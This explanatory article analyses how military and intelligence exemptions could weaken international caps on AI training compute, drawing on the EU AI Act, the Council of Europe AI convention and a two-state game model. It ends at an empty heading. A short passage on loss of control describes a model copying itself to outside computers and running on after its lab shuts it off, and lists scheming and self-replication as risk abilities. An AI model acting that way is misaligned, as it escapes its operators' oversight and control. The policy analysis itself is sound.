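# Military and intelligence exemptions from limits on AI training

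## What would a limit on AI training restrict, and what would a defence exemption allow?

Military and intelligence exemptions from limits on AI training would let a state's defence and intelligence programmes train larger AI models than a law or treaty permits anyone else to train. The limit is a training cap, a legal maximum on the computation used to train any one model. Since 2023 researchers and campaigners have drafted several such caps, mostly as treaties between states, because they fear that much larger models would escape their operators' control or give dangerous people new ways to do harm. As of December 2026 no international training cap is in force, so any exemption from one is also hypothetical. The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI set other kinds of rules, but both already contain exemptions for defence and national security.

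The first question is whether states that accepted a cap on AI training for their companies would insist on exempting their own programmes. The second is how much the exemption would weaken the cap's protection. That depends on which danger the cap is meant to prevent, and also largely on how the exemption is worded.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one step of arithmetic on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare this total to the distance a car has travelled in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The car's speed corresponds to FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip computes.

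Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy about 5,300 of these chips for a week, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy about 100,000 for a year. Real runs would need more chips because chips operate well below their rated speed in practice, though newer chips would reduce the number.

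Lawmakers use this number because it tracks ability fairly well and is easy to count. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink in a regular way as training compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws, and models with smaller errors tend to be able to do more. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and that an outsider such as a cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 strategy paper, bases its case on hardware because chips, unlike algorithms, are physical objects whose whereabouts a government can control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rejects direct tests of dangerous abilities as the trigger because a test cannot catch a failure that nobody thought to test for. Rival governments can also agree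 on a compute count without agreeing about what makes a model dangerous.

Compute is still an imperfect proxy for capability, because better algorithms reach the same ability with less of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this effect by fixing a level of capability, finding the first model to reach it, and fitting a line through later models that matched it with less compute. A fixed compute cap therefore allows slightly more capable models each year, and most drafters provide for regular revision.

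Post-training can also weaken a limit on training compute. After the main run, known as pre-training, developers refine a model with further examples and feedback. Heim and Koessler estimate that the gain is equivalent to up to 5 to 20 times the original compute, and Pistillo and colleagues estimate 5 to 30 times. Yet as of 2024, post-training usually took only about 1% of the pre-training compute. Sources disagree on whether to count this compute towards a limit. The EU AI Act counts it, along with the compute spent on generating synthetic data, while Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) has the strictest rule, under which a small model trained on a large model's outputs must include the large model's compute in its total.

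The leak also doesn't affect every ability equally. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates how high models can score after post-training on a given pre-training budget. On some tasks, scores soon reach a stable ceiling that depends on model size, but in mathematics the ceiling kept moving over time. A cap would therefore limit performance on those tasks much more effectively than it would limit performance in mathematics.

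A developer can also make a model more capable by using more computing when it runs, for example by having it produce many answers and keeping the best, or by letting it reason longer before it replies. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 with enough computing at the time of use. These figures are an illustration, not a measurement, but a hundredfold gap would exceed most safety margins.

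*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes Sara Hooker's criticism that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler defend thresholds, but only as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. They argue that compute alone should generally not determine what restrictions a developer faces. A training cap would restrict developers on the basis of compute alone, so even this defence of thresholds offers it limited support.

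### The ceilings proposed so far

The thresholds that governments have adopted work as filters. Ansari lists two examples, neither of which prohibits training. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is in force and brings extra duties for the developer. The 10^26 FLOP threshold in a 2023 US executive order required reports to the government until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

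Proposals for actual bans come from outside government. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is one of the earliest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a longer one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in several plans, including *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and others. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes another draft treaty, by Tolga Bilge.

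| Proposal | No training above (FLOP) | Lesser restrictions from (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 | 10^21, regulation |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22, approval and monitoring |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given |
| Bilge, in Scholefield and colleagues | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^23, joint international laboratory only |
| *A Narrow Path*, in Koopmanschap and Barten | 10^27 | 10^25, licence |
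| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25, registration |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is debatable. Koopmanschap and Barten class their proposal as a ban, but the proposal gives 10^25 as an example of a ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

The caps in these bans range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. A cap of 10^24 would forbid training runs of a size that companies have already carried out. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and anyone can download both models. A cap of 10^27 is about 48 times the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP estimated for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Heim and Koessler reported that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. If that pace held, the largest runs would have reached 10^27 FLOP a little under three years after GPT-4's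 release, so the cap would be roughly the size of the largest runs in 2026.

The higher the cap, the fewer governments would benefit from an exemption. Any ministry that could rent a few thousand chips would gain something from being exempt from a 10^24 FLOP cap, but only a handful of states could assemble a cluster large enough for an exemption from a 10^27 FLOP cap to matter.

### Aiming a cap at one danger

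A capability-targeted cap limits training to a level chosen to keep models from reaching one named dangerous capability. The US order of 2023 had a similar rule, but exceeding its threshold triggered a reporting requirement, not a ban. The general threshold was 10^26 FLOP, but it was 10^23 for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. The drafters set the lower threshold because they were worried about biological weapons and knew that a specialised model needs far less compute than a general one.

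To set such a cap, regulators would need evidence of how much training compute produces the capability. Suppose tests found it only in models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. A cap just under 10^26 would be much too high, because post-training equivalent to 30 times more compute could give a model trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP the same capability. In Ansari's illustration, extra computing when the model is used could do the same for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Better algorithms would then lower the safe level each year. Nobody knows how much training compute produces the gravest capabilities. Scher and colleagues concede that no one knows what scale of training is dangerous, and give this as their reason for setting the cap low.

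Drafters have two kinds of danger in mind, loss of control and misuse. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. For example, a model that a laboratory uses for software work could copy itself to computers elsewhere and keep running there after the laboratory has switched off the original. Misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause serious harm. A small group with little scientific training might, for instance, follow a model's guidance to make a pathogen and then release it.

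Misuse requires someone who has access to the model and wants to do harm, but loss of control can happen even when the operators are careful and well-meaning.

Compute is also a better guide to the danger of losing control of AI than to the danger of its misuse. Scholefield and colleagues list the abilities that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* associates with loss of control, which include scheming, persuasion, self-replication and the ability to do AI research. These are mostly broad skills, of the kind that general-purpose models have acquired as they have grown larger. Weapons work can be narrower. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that adversaries can get weaponisable capabilities from small systems built for one task, using specialised data and ordinary hardware, so compute controls harden "only a high-end perimeter". This is a serious objection to a cap aimed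 at misuse, but it has less force against the proposal by Scher and colleagues, who are chiefly concerned with AI systems that humans could not control and treat protection against misuse as a further benefit. Miotti's draft names both dangers in its preamble.

### Five ways to write an exemption

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^25 FLOP, and a defence ministry wants a model that can read satellite images, intercepted messages and computer code. It pays a private AI company to train the model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the company's commercial data centre. The result would be what the EU AI Act calls a general-purpose AI model, one that can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. The run would be illegal under Miotti's draft, which covers "civilian or military" development. Depending on its wording, a defence exemption could make the project an exempt programme, meaning a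 state project that may train above the cap.

The broadest exemption is a scope exclusion, a clause stating that the treaty does not apply to defence or national security at all. The ministry could then lawfully carry out its training run without measuring or reporting it. Other governments could still dispute that the project is really about defence, but they would have little evidence.

An exemption by purpose covers models intended for military or intelligence use, whoever builds them and wherever. The training run is exempt because of the ministry's stated aim. But that aim does not limit what the model can do, and if the company later sells a version to banks or hospitals, the sale may breach the treaty long after training has ended. The wording of an exemption can also create a loophole. Pistillo and colleagues note that under the US order a developer could have trained on every known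 protein sequence and still have avoided the biological threshold, provided that the training data as a whole were not "primarily" biological. A company could exploit an exemption for "primarily military" models in the opposite way, by adding enough military data to a commercial model to qualify.

If the treaty binds companies but not state bodies, the run as planned is illegal, but the ministry can make it legal by hiring the engineers, renting the machines and training the identical model itself. This kind of exemption can arise even if nobody writes the word "defence". *Keep the Future Human* gives an example of how a pause might begin, in which the US government asks "all companies" with ties to the country to stop runs above 10^27 FLOP. That request would not cover a ministry.

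Under an exemption by facility, the treaty lists military sites where the cap does not apply. A training run that is illegal in a commercial data centre becomes legal once the company's staff move it to a listed base. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would similarly leave some data centres out of monitoring, because their chips are too few or of the wrong type for large training runs. They warn, however, that developers may learn to link small sites together. A military list would leave out sites for the sake of secrecy, including those that could train the largest models. The other parties would at least know where the exempt computing is, and they could try to limit how many chips go in.

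Finally, a treaty might apply the cap to the ministry too but let its government waive it. A training run above the cap would then be illegal until a minister signed a waiver. This can end up as permissive as a scope exclusion, but someone has to make the decision and sign it, and the treaty could require notice to the other parties or an expiry date. How permissive it is depends largely on whether the government can grant itself the waiver. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, part of a draft treaty published alongside a 2025 book on superintelligence, requires a two-thirds vote of an international executive council to approve exceptions for specific activities. Under that rule, the ministry would have to persuade other governments, quite possibly including those whose messages it wants the model to read.

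## How do existing AI laws and treaties exempt defence and intelligence?

The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both exclude defence from their scope, which is the broadest form of exemption. The AI Act's exclusion also depends on purpose, so it has the same weaknesses as an exemption by purpose. Neither text limits training compute, but governments have already agreed to this wording, so negotiators of a training cap would probably start from it.

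### Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates the EU's single market, and its duties fall mainly on providers, who develop AI systems or general-purpose AI models and bring them to market, and on organisations that use the systems. Article 2(3) covers defence in the current text, as consolidated in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It preserves member states' powers over national security, whatever body they entrust with the work. It also excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as they are marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The same exclusion applies to systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes.

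The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone the obligations for high-risk systems and simplify paperwork for smaller firms. The amending regulation, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaced paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and added a paragraph 13. It did not change the exclusions for defence and research adopted in 2024.

The word "exclusively" narrows the Act's defence exclusion. The preamble explains how in *Recital 24*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Suppose a contractor builds a system that analyses satellite images for a defence ministry. The system is outside the Act while the ministry is the only customer. If the contractor also offers it to insurers to assess flood damage, the system has a civilian purpose too, so the contractor must comply with the Act. The ministry's own use stays exempt, as it would if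 the ministry had bought an ordinary commercial product and used it for military purposes.

The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a summary for the public, describes exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes. This description is slightly misleading, because the exemption in Article 2(3) depends on what people market or use a system for. An army can use a civilian system without following the Act, and a system designed for an army loses its exemption when the police use it for ordinary law enforcement.

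The Act's exclusion covers a company that runs an intelligence system for a government as well as the government itself. It applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", and Recital 24 confirms that this includes private entities.

Recital 24 also covers systems that begin in the military and later move to civilian use, even temporarily. Whoever uses the system for the new purpose must make sure it complies. This works for product rules, because a hospital that takes over an army's diagnostic software can still test, document and correct it. It would not work for a training cap, because nobody can reduce the compute already used to train a model. A treaty could only forbid the civilian use or accept it.

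The recital bases the exclusion partly on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. It also cites the operational needs of national security agencies and the national rules that already apply to them. For defence, it adds that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI used with lethal force. These arguments are largely about who in Europe can make the rules, and they have little bearing on a training cap. States negotiating a cap would use their own sovereign powers, and the resulting treaty would be public international law. If anything, the recital's reasoning about defence supports including military AI in a treaty.

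### A model sold to an army, and a model kept by a ministry

The exemption in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act covers AI "systems" but does not mention general-purpose AI "models". A model is a component, and a system is the product built around it. The drafters could have included both, as they did in the research exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8), which cover "AI systems or AI models". Whether or not the omission was deliberate, it matters for limits on training because the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to models.

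A company that sells a general-purpose model to both the public and an army has placed the model on the EU market. The company must therefore meet the EU AI Act's duties for such models, including the extra duties for those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the military sale doesn't exempt it. The Act still doesn't apply to a system that the army builds on the model for its own use.

The position is less clear if the ministry is the only customer. Under the Act's definitions, a company makes a model available when it supplies it on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity". That arguably includes being paid to deliver a model to a ministry, and Article 2(3) exempts only the finished system. Read literally, the Act would therefore impose the ordinary duties for general-purpose models on the company even if the model were secret and military. The company could reply that the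 article's opening sentence protects member states' powers over national security "in any event". This argument is stronger for a model supplied to an intelligence agency than for one supplied to an army, because that phrase does not mention defence. An army's supplier could still argue that defence is one of the "areas outside the scope of Union law" that the same sentence excludes.

On the wording of the EU AI Act, a ministry that trains a model itself and never markets it does not need the military exclusion to avoid the Act's rules for models. The Act treats public authorities as providers, but those rules apply to providers who place models on the market, and a model that stays inside a ministry has not been supplied commercially to anyone. The ministry needs the exclusion, in Article 2(3), only when it builds a system on the model and begins to use it, which counts as putting a system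 into service.

Article 2(8) has the same effect for everyone else. It excludes research, testing and development, including training, before a system or model is marketed or put into service, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The Act would not apply to a 10^27 FLOP training run if the company kept the model in the laboratory. Article 2(6) also excludes systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research, so a defence laboratory could keep using a model in its research without relying on the military exclusion.

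Such exclusions are reasonable in a law about products, since an unreleased product can harm few customers. An exclusion like Article 2(8) would nullify a training cap, because it would exempt the stage that the cap regulates. An exclusion like Article 2(3) would be hard to apply to a cap. Regulators can look at how an army uses a finished system, but inspectors enforcing a cap would have to judge a model's purpose before or during training, when there is little evidence of it beyond what the developer says.

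### Three exclusions in the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention requires its parties to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its rules apply by default to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, while each party can choose how to address the risks from other private activity. The convention would therefore cover a company training a model under a contract with a ministry if it were not for the exclusions in Article 3.

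The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report (2024) explains these exclusions, but it is a guide to the treaty, not an authoritative interpretation of it.

| Exclusion | What it leaves out | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| National security, Article 3(2) | Activities to protect a party's national security interests, whoever carries them out | The activities must respect international law, including human rights obligations, and democratic processes and institutions |
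| Research and development, Article 3(3) | Work on systems that are not yet available for use | The exclusion lapses if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| National defence, Article 3(4) | All matters relating to national defence | None in the convention, though other international law still applies |

Under the national security exclusion, a party "is not required to apply" the convention to its intelligence services, but it may. The exclusion applies only to the extent that an activity concerns national security, so the convention still covers a dual-use system intended for another purpose. The convention also covers ordinary police work, unless national security is at stake.

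The defence exclusion is simpler and broader. Its language comes from the Council of Europe's own Statute, which places national defence outside the organisation's scope. Under this convention, an intelligence service therefore has to meet conditions that an army does not. A government whose intelligence service belongs to the defence ministry would have an obvious reason to classify the service's work as defence.

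The research exclusion is narrower than the AI Act's because it is conditional and temporary. According to the Explanatory Report, a system that emerges from exempt research should in principle comply once it becomes available, including in how it was designed and developed. A training cap could use a similar retrospective rule to keep exempt research models off the market, but the rule would apply too late to prevent dangers that arise during training.

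By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Israel, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needed four more ratifications, including all three required from member states.

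In an analysis reported by Portfolio, the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but so far it works mainly as a signal. Governments that sign gain a reputation for supporting AI rules based on human rights, and until they ratify they owe only the general duty of signatories not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose. The drafters left out defence completely, but two years later no state had ratified, so the exemption was clearly not enough to bring states in quickly. This is weak evidence about the common argument that states will join a treaty only if it exempts defence, because the delay may have mundane causes, such as the time that parliaments take.

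### How the exemptions were negotiated

*The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) traces the Act's wording to an older dispute over surveillance between the member states and the EU's Court of Justice. The court had long required governments to interpret security exceptions to EU law strictly. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it went further and held that the national security exception covers only what governments do without involving private companies. When a state imposes obligations on companies in a field that EU law touches, EU law applies and the court can review the measures.

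Member states responded in 2021 by proposing a broader exception, covering both public and private bodies, in a draft regulation on the privacy of electronic communications. That draft had still not been adopted when Vogiatzoglou wrote in December 2024. By then, negotiators had added almost the same words to the AI Act in the final stages of its negotiation. The phrase about "the type of entity" therefore looks like an attempt by governments to win back what they had lost in court, and it had nothing to do with the risks of training large models.

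The Council of Europe's 46 members, the EU and 11 other states negotiated the convention, with 68 representatives of civil society and industry as observers. Babická and Giacomin, in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, report that the European Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion of systems developed exclusively for national security and defence, to match the AI Act. Civil society organisations and human rights bodies recommended against this, but the drafters did not follow their advice. The research exclusion also narrowed the convention, since the original version had expressly covered design and development. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel reportedly asked for the convention to leave out the private sector.

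The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) recommended that the EU join the convention. It argued that the AI Act already covered the convention's scope, including the exemptions for research, national security and military activities. The Commission used this overlap as part of its legal case for the EU to conclude the convention under its single-market powers.

The Act and the convention were therefore not independent decisions to exempt defence, because the EU helped to write both and the Commission wanted the convention to follow the Act. The wording about private entities came from a dispute over surveillance, and the convention's defence clause came from the Statute of an organisation that does not deal with defence.

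### What critics fear, and what still binds security agencies

Critics of the AI Act's exclusion include the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Their main fear, as Vogiatzoglou summarises it, is that governments will cite national security for work that has little to do with it, such as managing borders. Member states have no common definition of national security, and governments had already invoked it broadly to avoid EU oversight in the Pegasus spyware scandal.

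The Court of Justice has tried to distinguish national security from public security, which the AI Act does cover. In its 2020 ruling, it defined national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including against terrorism. EU law defines public security in very similar terms. The court separates the two by the kind of threat. A threat to national security is serious and either present or foreseeable, while public security concerns the general and permanent risk of disturbances and crime. Vogiatzoglou points out that a developer can't apply this test in advance, because when it puts a system on the market, nobody knows which threats the system will be used against.

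A training cap would have the same difficulty, probably in a worse form, because a general-purpose model still has thousands of possible uses when its developer trains it.

Babická and Giacomin, writing for the International Commission of Jurists, object on principle to the exclusions in the Council of Europe's AI convention. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. It lets governments restrict certain rights, such as privacy and free expression, when the restriction is provided for by law and necessary in a democratic society, and it permits wider departures in wartime. A blanket exclusion removes that case-by-case test. Babická and Giacomin also warn that technologies often begin in military projects and are later put to civilian uses, sometimes unexpectedly. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, likewise expects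 the AI convention's exemptions, including the latitude it allows for most private activity, to limit its effectiveness.

Defenders of the exclusions can reply that security agencies are still bound by law. The convention itself requires national security work to respect human rights law, and states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights remain answerable under it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its directive on police data both exclude national security activities, but the 2020 ruling limits that exclusion to purely governmental work. If an agency uses personal data that an internet provider collected, data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply. Vogiatzoglou argues that the court's rulings rank above the AI Act, so a future case could narrow Article 2(3) as well.

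The other laws that still bind an exempt agency help protect people's rights, but they are much less useful for limiting training. Data protection law might restrict which personal data an agency uses to train a model, and human rights law might restrict what it does with the model afterwards, but neither limits how large the model can be. An agency could train on satellite images and computer code with ten times the permitted compute without breaching anyone's privacy. If a treaty exempted that training run from its compute cap, none of these laws would limit the run's size.

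### How far the precedent carries over to a training cap

The strongest reason to expect a similar exemption from a training cap is that no party volunteered to go without one under the AI convention. Babická and Giacomin urged states to apply the convention to national defence as far as possible. The Dutch Treaty Database lists formal declarations by the EU, Norway and Ukraine, but these concern private companies or territory. None extends the convention to the party's own armed forces or intelligence services. Governments could still do this without a declaration, but there is no sign in these documents that they wanted to.

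The documents are much weaker evidence that governments have considered whether a training cap could safely exempt military programmes. The AI Act's drafters wanted to protect people from harmful products and uses, and the convention's drafters wanted to protect their rights. Both could exempt the army without undoing everyone else's protection. A job applicant whom a company screens with well-tested software is no worse off because an army uses untested software elsewhere. This may not hold for a training cap, because a model that escaped from an exempt programme could endanger the people the cap was meant to protect.

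Governments would also have far more at stake in an exemption from a training cap than in the AI Act's exception in Article 2(3). Vogiatzoglou suspects that the Act's exception may turn out to be more of a power play than a rule that matters in practice. Security agencies often depend on industry to build their systems, and a developer with both civilian and security customers would have to maintain two versions to benefit. The Act's technical requirements are basic enough that avoiding them may not be worth the expense. An exemption from a training cap would let a government have a model that no company could lawfully train. Governments might therefore fight harder for it than they did for Article 2(3), and rival governments would have more reason to refuse it.

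The European Convention on Human Rights is another precedent for negotiators. It applies to security agencies but allows limited departures from its rules, so it is closer to a waiver than to a scope exclusion. The Council of Europe's members accepted that approach for their intelligence services long before they wrote the exclusions in the AI convention. Because they have agreed to both kinds of rule, they could break their habit of preferring scope exclusions in AI law if they thought the danger justified it.

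None of this is direct evidence about China, which did not help negotiate or sign the AI convention. The United States helped negotiate the convention and signed it, but has not ratified it. Because the convention leaves out national defence, the US position on it does not show whether the country would accept limits on its military programmes.

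## Would the major powers accept a limit that also bound their own programmes?

The United States and China made several statements about AI in 2026, but none would limit the size of the models that either country's armed forces train. This does not amount to a refusal, because a cap on military training does not seem to have been under discussion. Both governments have strong reasons to want an exemption, but a well-designed treaty could address some of those reasons much better than others.

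### Why governments would want an exemption

The main reason a major power might refuse is fear that a rival will secretly get ahead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example about artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than people at almost all mental work. Suppose US leaders believe that building it would carry a 10% chance of losing control of it and endangering human survival. Suppose they also see a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back, and think Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control. A government that cares above all about its own survival would go ahead, because the 10% risk from building is lower than the 20% risk from holding back.

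The 20% in this example is an estimate of what the rival will do, so a treaty could change it. If inspections convinced US leaders that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5%, by the same reasoning they would hold back. A defence exemption lets a government avoid relying on that estimate, because it limits its companies but keeps the right to match whatever the rival might be doing in secret.

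Governments also want to keep their military computing hidden. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying without seeing so much that they threaten its security. For example, an intelligence agency might train a model on intercepted messages. Inspectors who checked the agency's data centre for illegal training runs could learn how much computing power the agency has and perhaps which countries it listens to.

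This problem is worse for technologies whose civilian and military versions look alike, and for those that armed forces use throughout their operations. General-purpose AI has both features, so Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about a limit on only the very largest projects, which need huge data centres that are visible by satellite, at least until developers can link many small sites together. A state could keep these large data centres separate from the computers that run its everyday military AI, so that inspectors at the data centres would learn little about the military computers.

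Some governments would object even to a limit that revealed nothing about their programmes, because they think outsiders should have no say over national security. The EU AI Act's exclusion for national security is one example, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that similar exclusions recur across its sample. It leaves defence rules out of its count, partly because governments often don't publish them and outsiders can't tell an unpublished rule from no rule. The UN's new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI also cover only non-military AI. President Trump said in November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

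Fear of a rival is the easiest of these motives for a treaty to address. A government with no other motive would give up its exemption if its rival did the same and inspectors could confirm it. A government that wants to protect its secrets would need inspections that reveal very little, and one that objects on grounds of sovereignty might refuse even then.

### The case for regulating civilian AI first

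If military limits are hard to negotiate, governments could start by limiting companies. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, argue that civilian AI should be the first priority. They define it as all AI except what the state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Elsewhere, they distinguish civilian from military AI by how it is used. A commercial model that an army buys is therefore civilian under the first definition but military under the second.

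Their first reason is that companies lead the field, so rules for companies would cover most of the danger. They cite estimates that US firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, while the US government invested about $3 billion. Industry also produced the overwhelming majority of that year's cutting-edge models.

The other reasons are political. All the leading AI states were already discussing domestic rules for civilian AI, and an international agreement could build on these. Arms control is slow and often fails, and Trager and colleagues do not want companies to go unregulated while states negotiate military limits. They also expect rules for companies to influence armed forces indirectly. Military technology depends heavily on civilian suppliers, and inspectors could test monitoring methods on companies before anyone asked a defence ministry to accept them.

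Trager and colleagues warn that competition between armed forces can be much more severe than competition between firms, and that states that have fallen behind may have the strongest incentive to cut corners on safety. They call the regulation of military AI urgent and want governments to pursue it in parallel with civilian regulation. Their paper therefore supports a treaty that covers companies now and armed forces later, rather than one that exempts armed forces permanently.

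The argument is strongest for the regulation that Trager and colleagues mainly propose. They want an international organisation to certify that countries regulate their AI industries properly, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how countries oversee airlines. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them AI chips. The threat of losing export markets would work well on a country with a large AI industry. It would put little direct pressure on a military programme, which has nothing to export, but a ban on chip sales might affect one directly.

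A training cap would also weaken the claim that companies are ahead of states in AI. Trager and colleagues mention a cap only in a footnote, saying it could reduce the risk from unprecedentedly large models while affecting only the leading AI firms. If the cap worked, those firms would stop training the largest models. Exempt state programmes could then overtake them, leaving the most dangerous work outside the rules for companies. In slides about the proposal, *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, Harack (2024) is suitably cautious, saying only that civilian AI "appears to be in the lead".

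A civilian-only cap could be worth having if the alternative were no cap. It would initially stop most of the largest training runs, and governments could extend it to their own programmes later. But by then some governments might have large programmes with budgets, staff and results to defend, and they would probably find a limit harder to accept than if it had applied to them from the start.

### A game between two states

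A simple game shows when a state would want an exemption and what it would lose by getting one. In the game, two equally advanced rivals, A and B, have capped AI training by their companies, and each must decide whether the cap should also cover its military programme.

V is what a state gains by being the only one with an exempt programme, and its rival loses the same amount. C is the loss each state suffers in a catastrophe, and p is the probability of catastrophe that each exempt programme adds. If both states have exempt programmes, their military gains cancel out but their risks add up. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

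| | B under the cap | B exempt |
|---|---|---|
| **A under the cap** | 0, 0 | −V − pC, V − pC |
| **A exempt** | V − pC, −V − pC | −2pC, −2pC |

If B stays under the cap, A gets V − pC with an exemption and 0 without one, so A prefers the exemption when V is greater than pC. If B is exempt, A gets −2pC with an exemption and −V − pC without one, so A prefers the exemption under the same condition. The same reasoning applies to B. When V is greater than pC, the two states are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, because each chooses exemption whatever the other does, and each ends up with −2pC, which is worse than the 0 they would get if both accepted the cap.

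Say that V is 10 and C is 100. These are made-up units, and nobody knows the real values.

| Risk from each exempt programme (p) | Result for the only exempt state | Result for its rival under the cap | Result for each if both are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | −10.1 | −0.2 |
| 2% | 8 | −12 | −4 |
| 15% | −5 | −25 | −30 |

The first row resembles a cap meant to prevent misuse. A defence ministry can screen its staff and keep its model on a closed network, so its programme would probably add little to the risk of a criminal or terrorist using AI to do harm. Both states would want the exemption and would lose almost nothing by having it. The second row is closer to a cap meant to prevent loss of control. Both states would still want the exemption, but the result would be 20 times worse for them. At any risk above 10%, as in the last row, pC is greater than V, and neither state would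 want an exemption even if its rival had one.

Each government's estimate of p therefore matters a great deal. A minister who puts the chance of losing control at 1% will demand an exemption that a minister who puts it at 15% would not want. The game also leaves out the rest of the world. Every other country would bear some of the risk from A's programme, but A has no selfish reason to consider that.

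A treaty would usually give all its parties the same exemption. Negotiators would then be choosing between capping both A and B and exempting both, and capping both would clearly be better. They might still choose the exemption because they expect cheating. Suppose A would obey a full cap but thinks there is a probability s that B would secretly break it. A's expected payoff is −s(V + pC) under the full cap and −2pC under the exemption, so the full cap is better for A when s is less than 2pC / (V + pC).

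If each programme carries a 2% risk, A would accept the full cap as long as it thought the chance that B would cheat was below one third. If the risk is 0.1%, that threshold falls to about 2%, so A would insist on an exemption unless it was almost certain that B would comply. States could therefore accept much weaker inspections for a cap on military programmes if the cap was meant to prevent loss of control than if it was meant to prevent misuse.

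All of this assumes that the two states are equal. If A is ahead, it keeps some advantage even when both are exempt. Suppose that advantage is worth 5 to A and −5 to B, with a 2% risk from each programme. When both are exempt, A gets 5 − 4 = 1 and B gets −5 − 4 = −9. A now prefers mutual exemption to a mutual cap, and better inspections would not change that. A would prefer the cap only if it believed that the risk was higher or that its lead was worth less.

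The United States may have less to gain than China from a cap on military programmes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the Chinese are "probably many years behind" in building their own chips. He also said that US laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If US leaders believe this, they would see a cap as giving up an advantage.

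### Do states want the lead, or only fear losing it?

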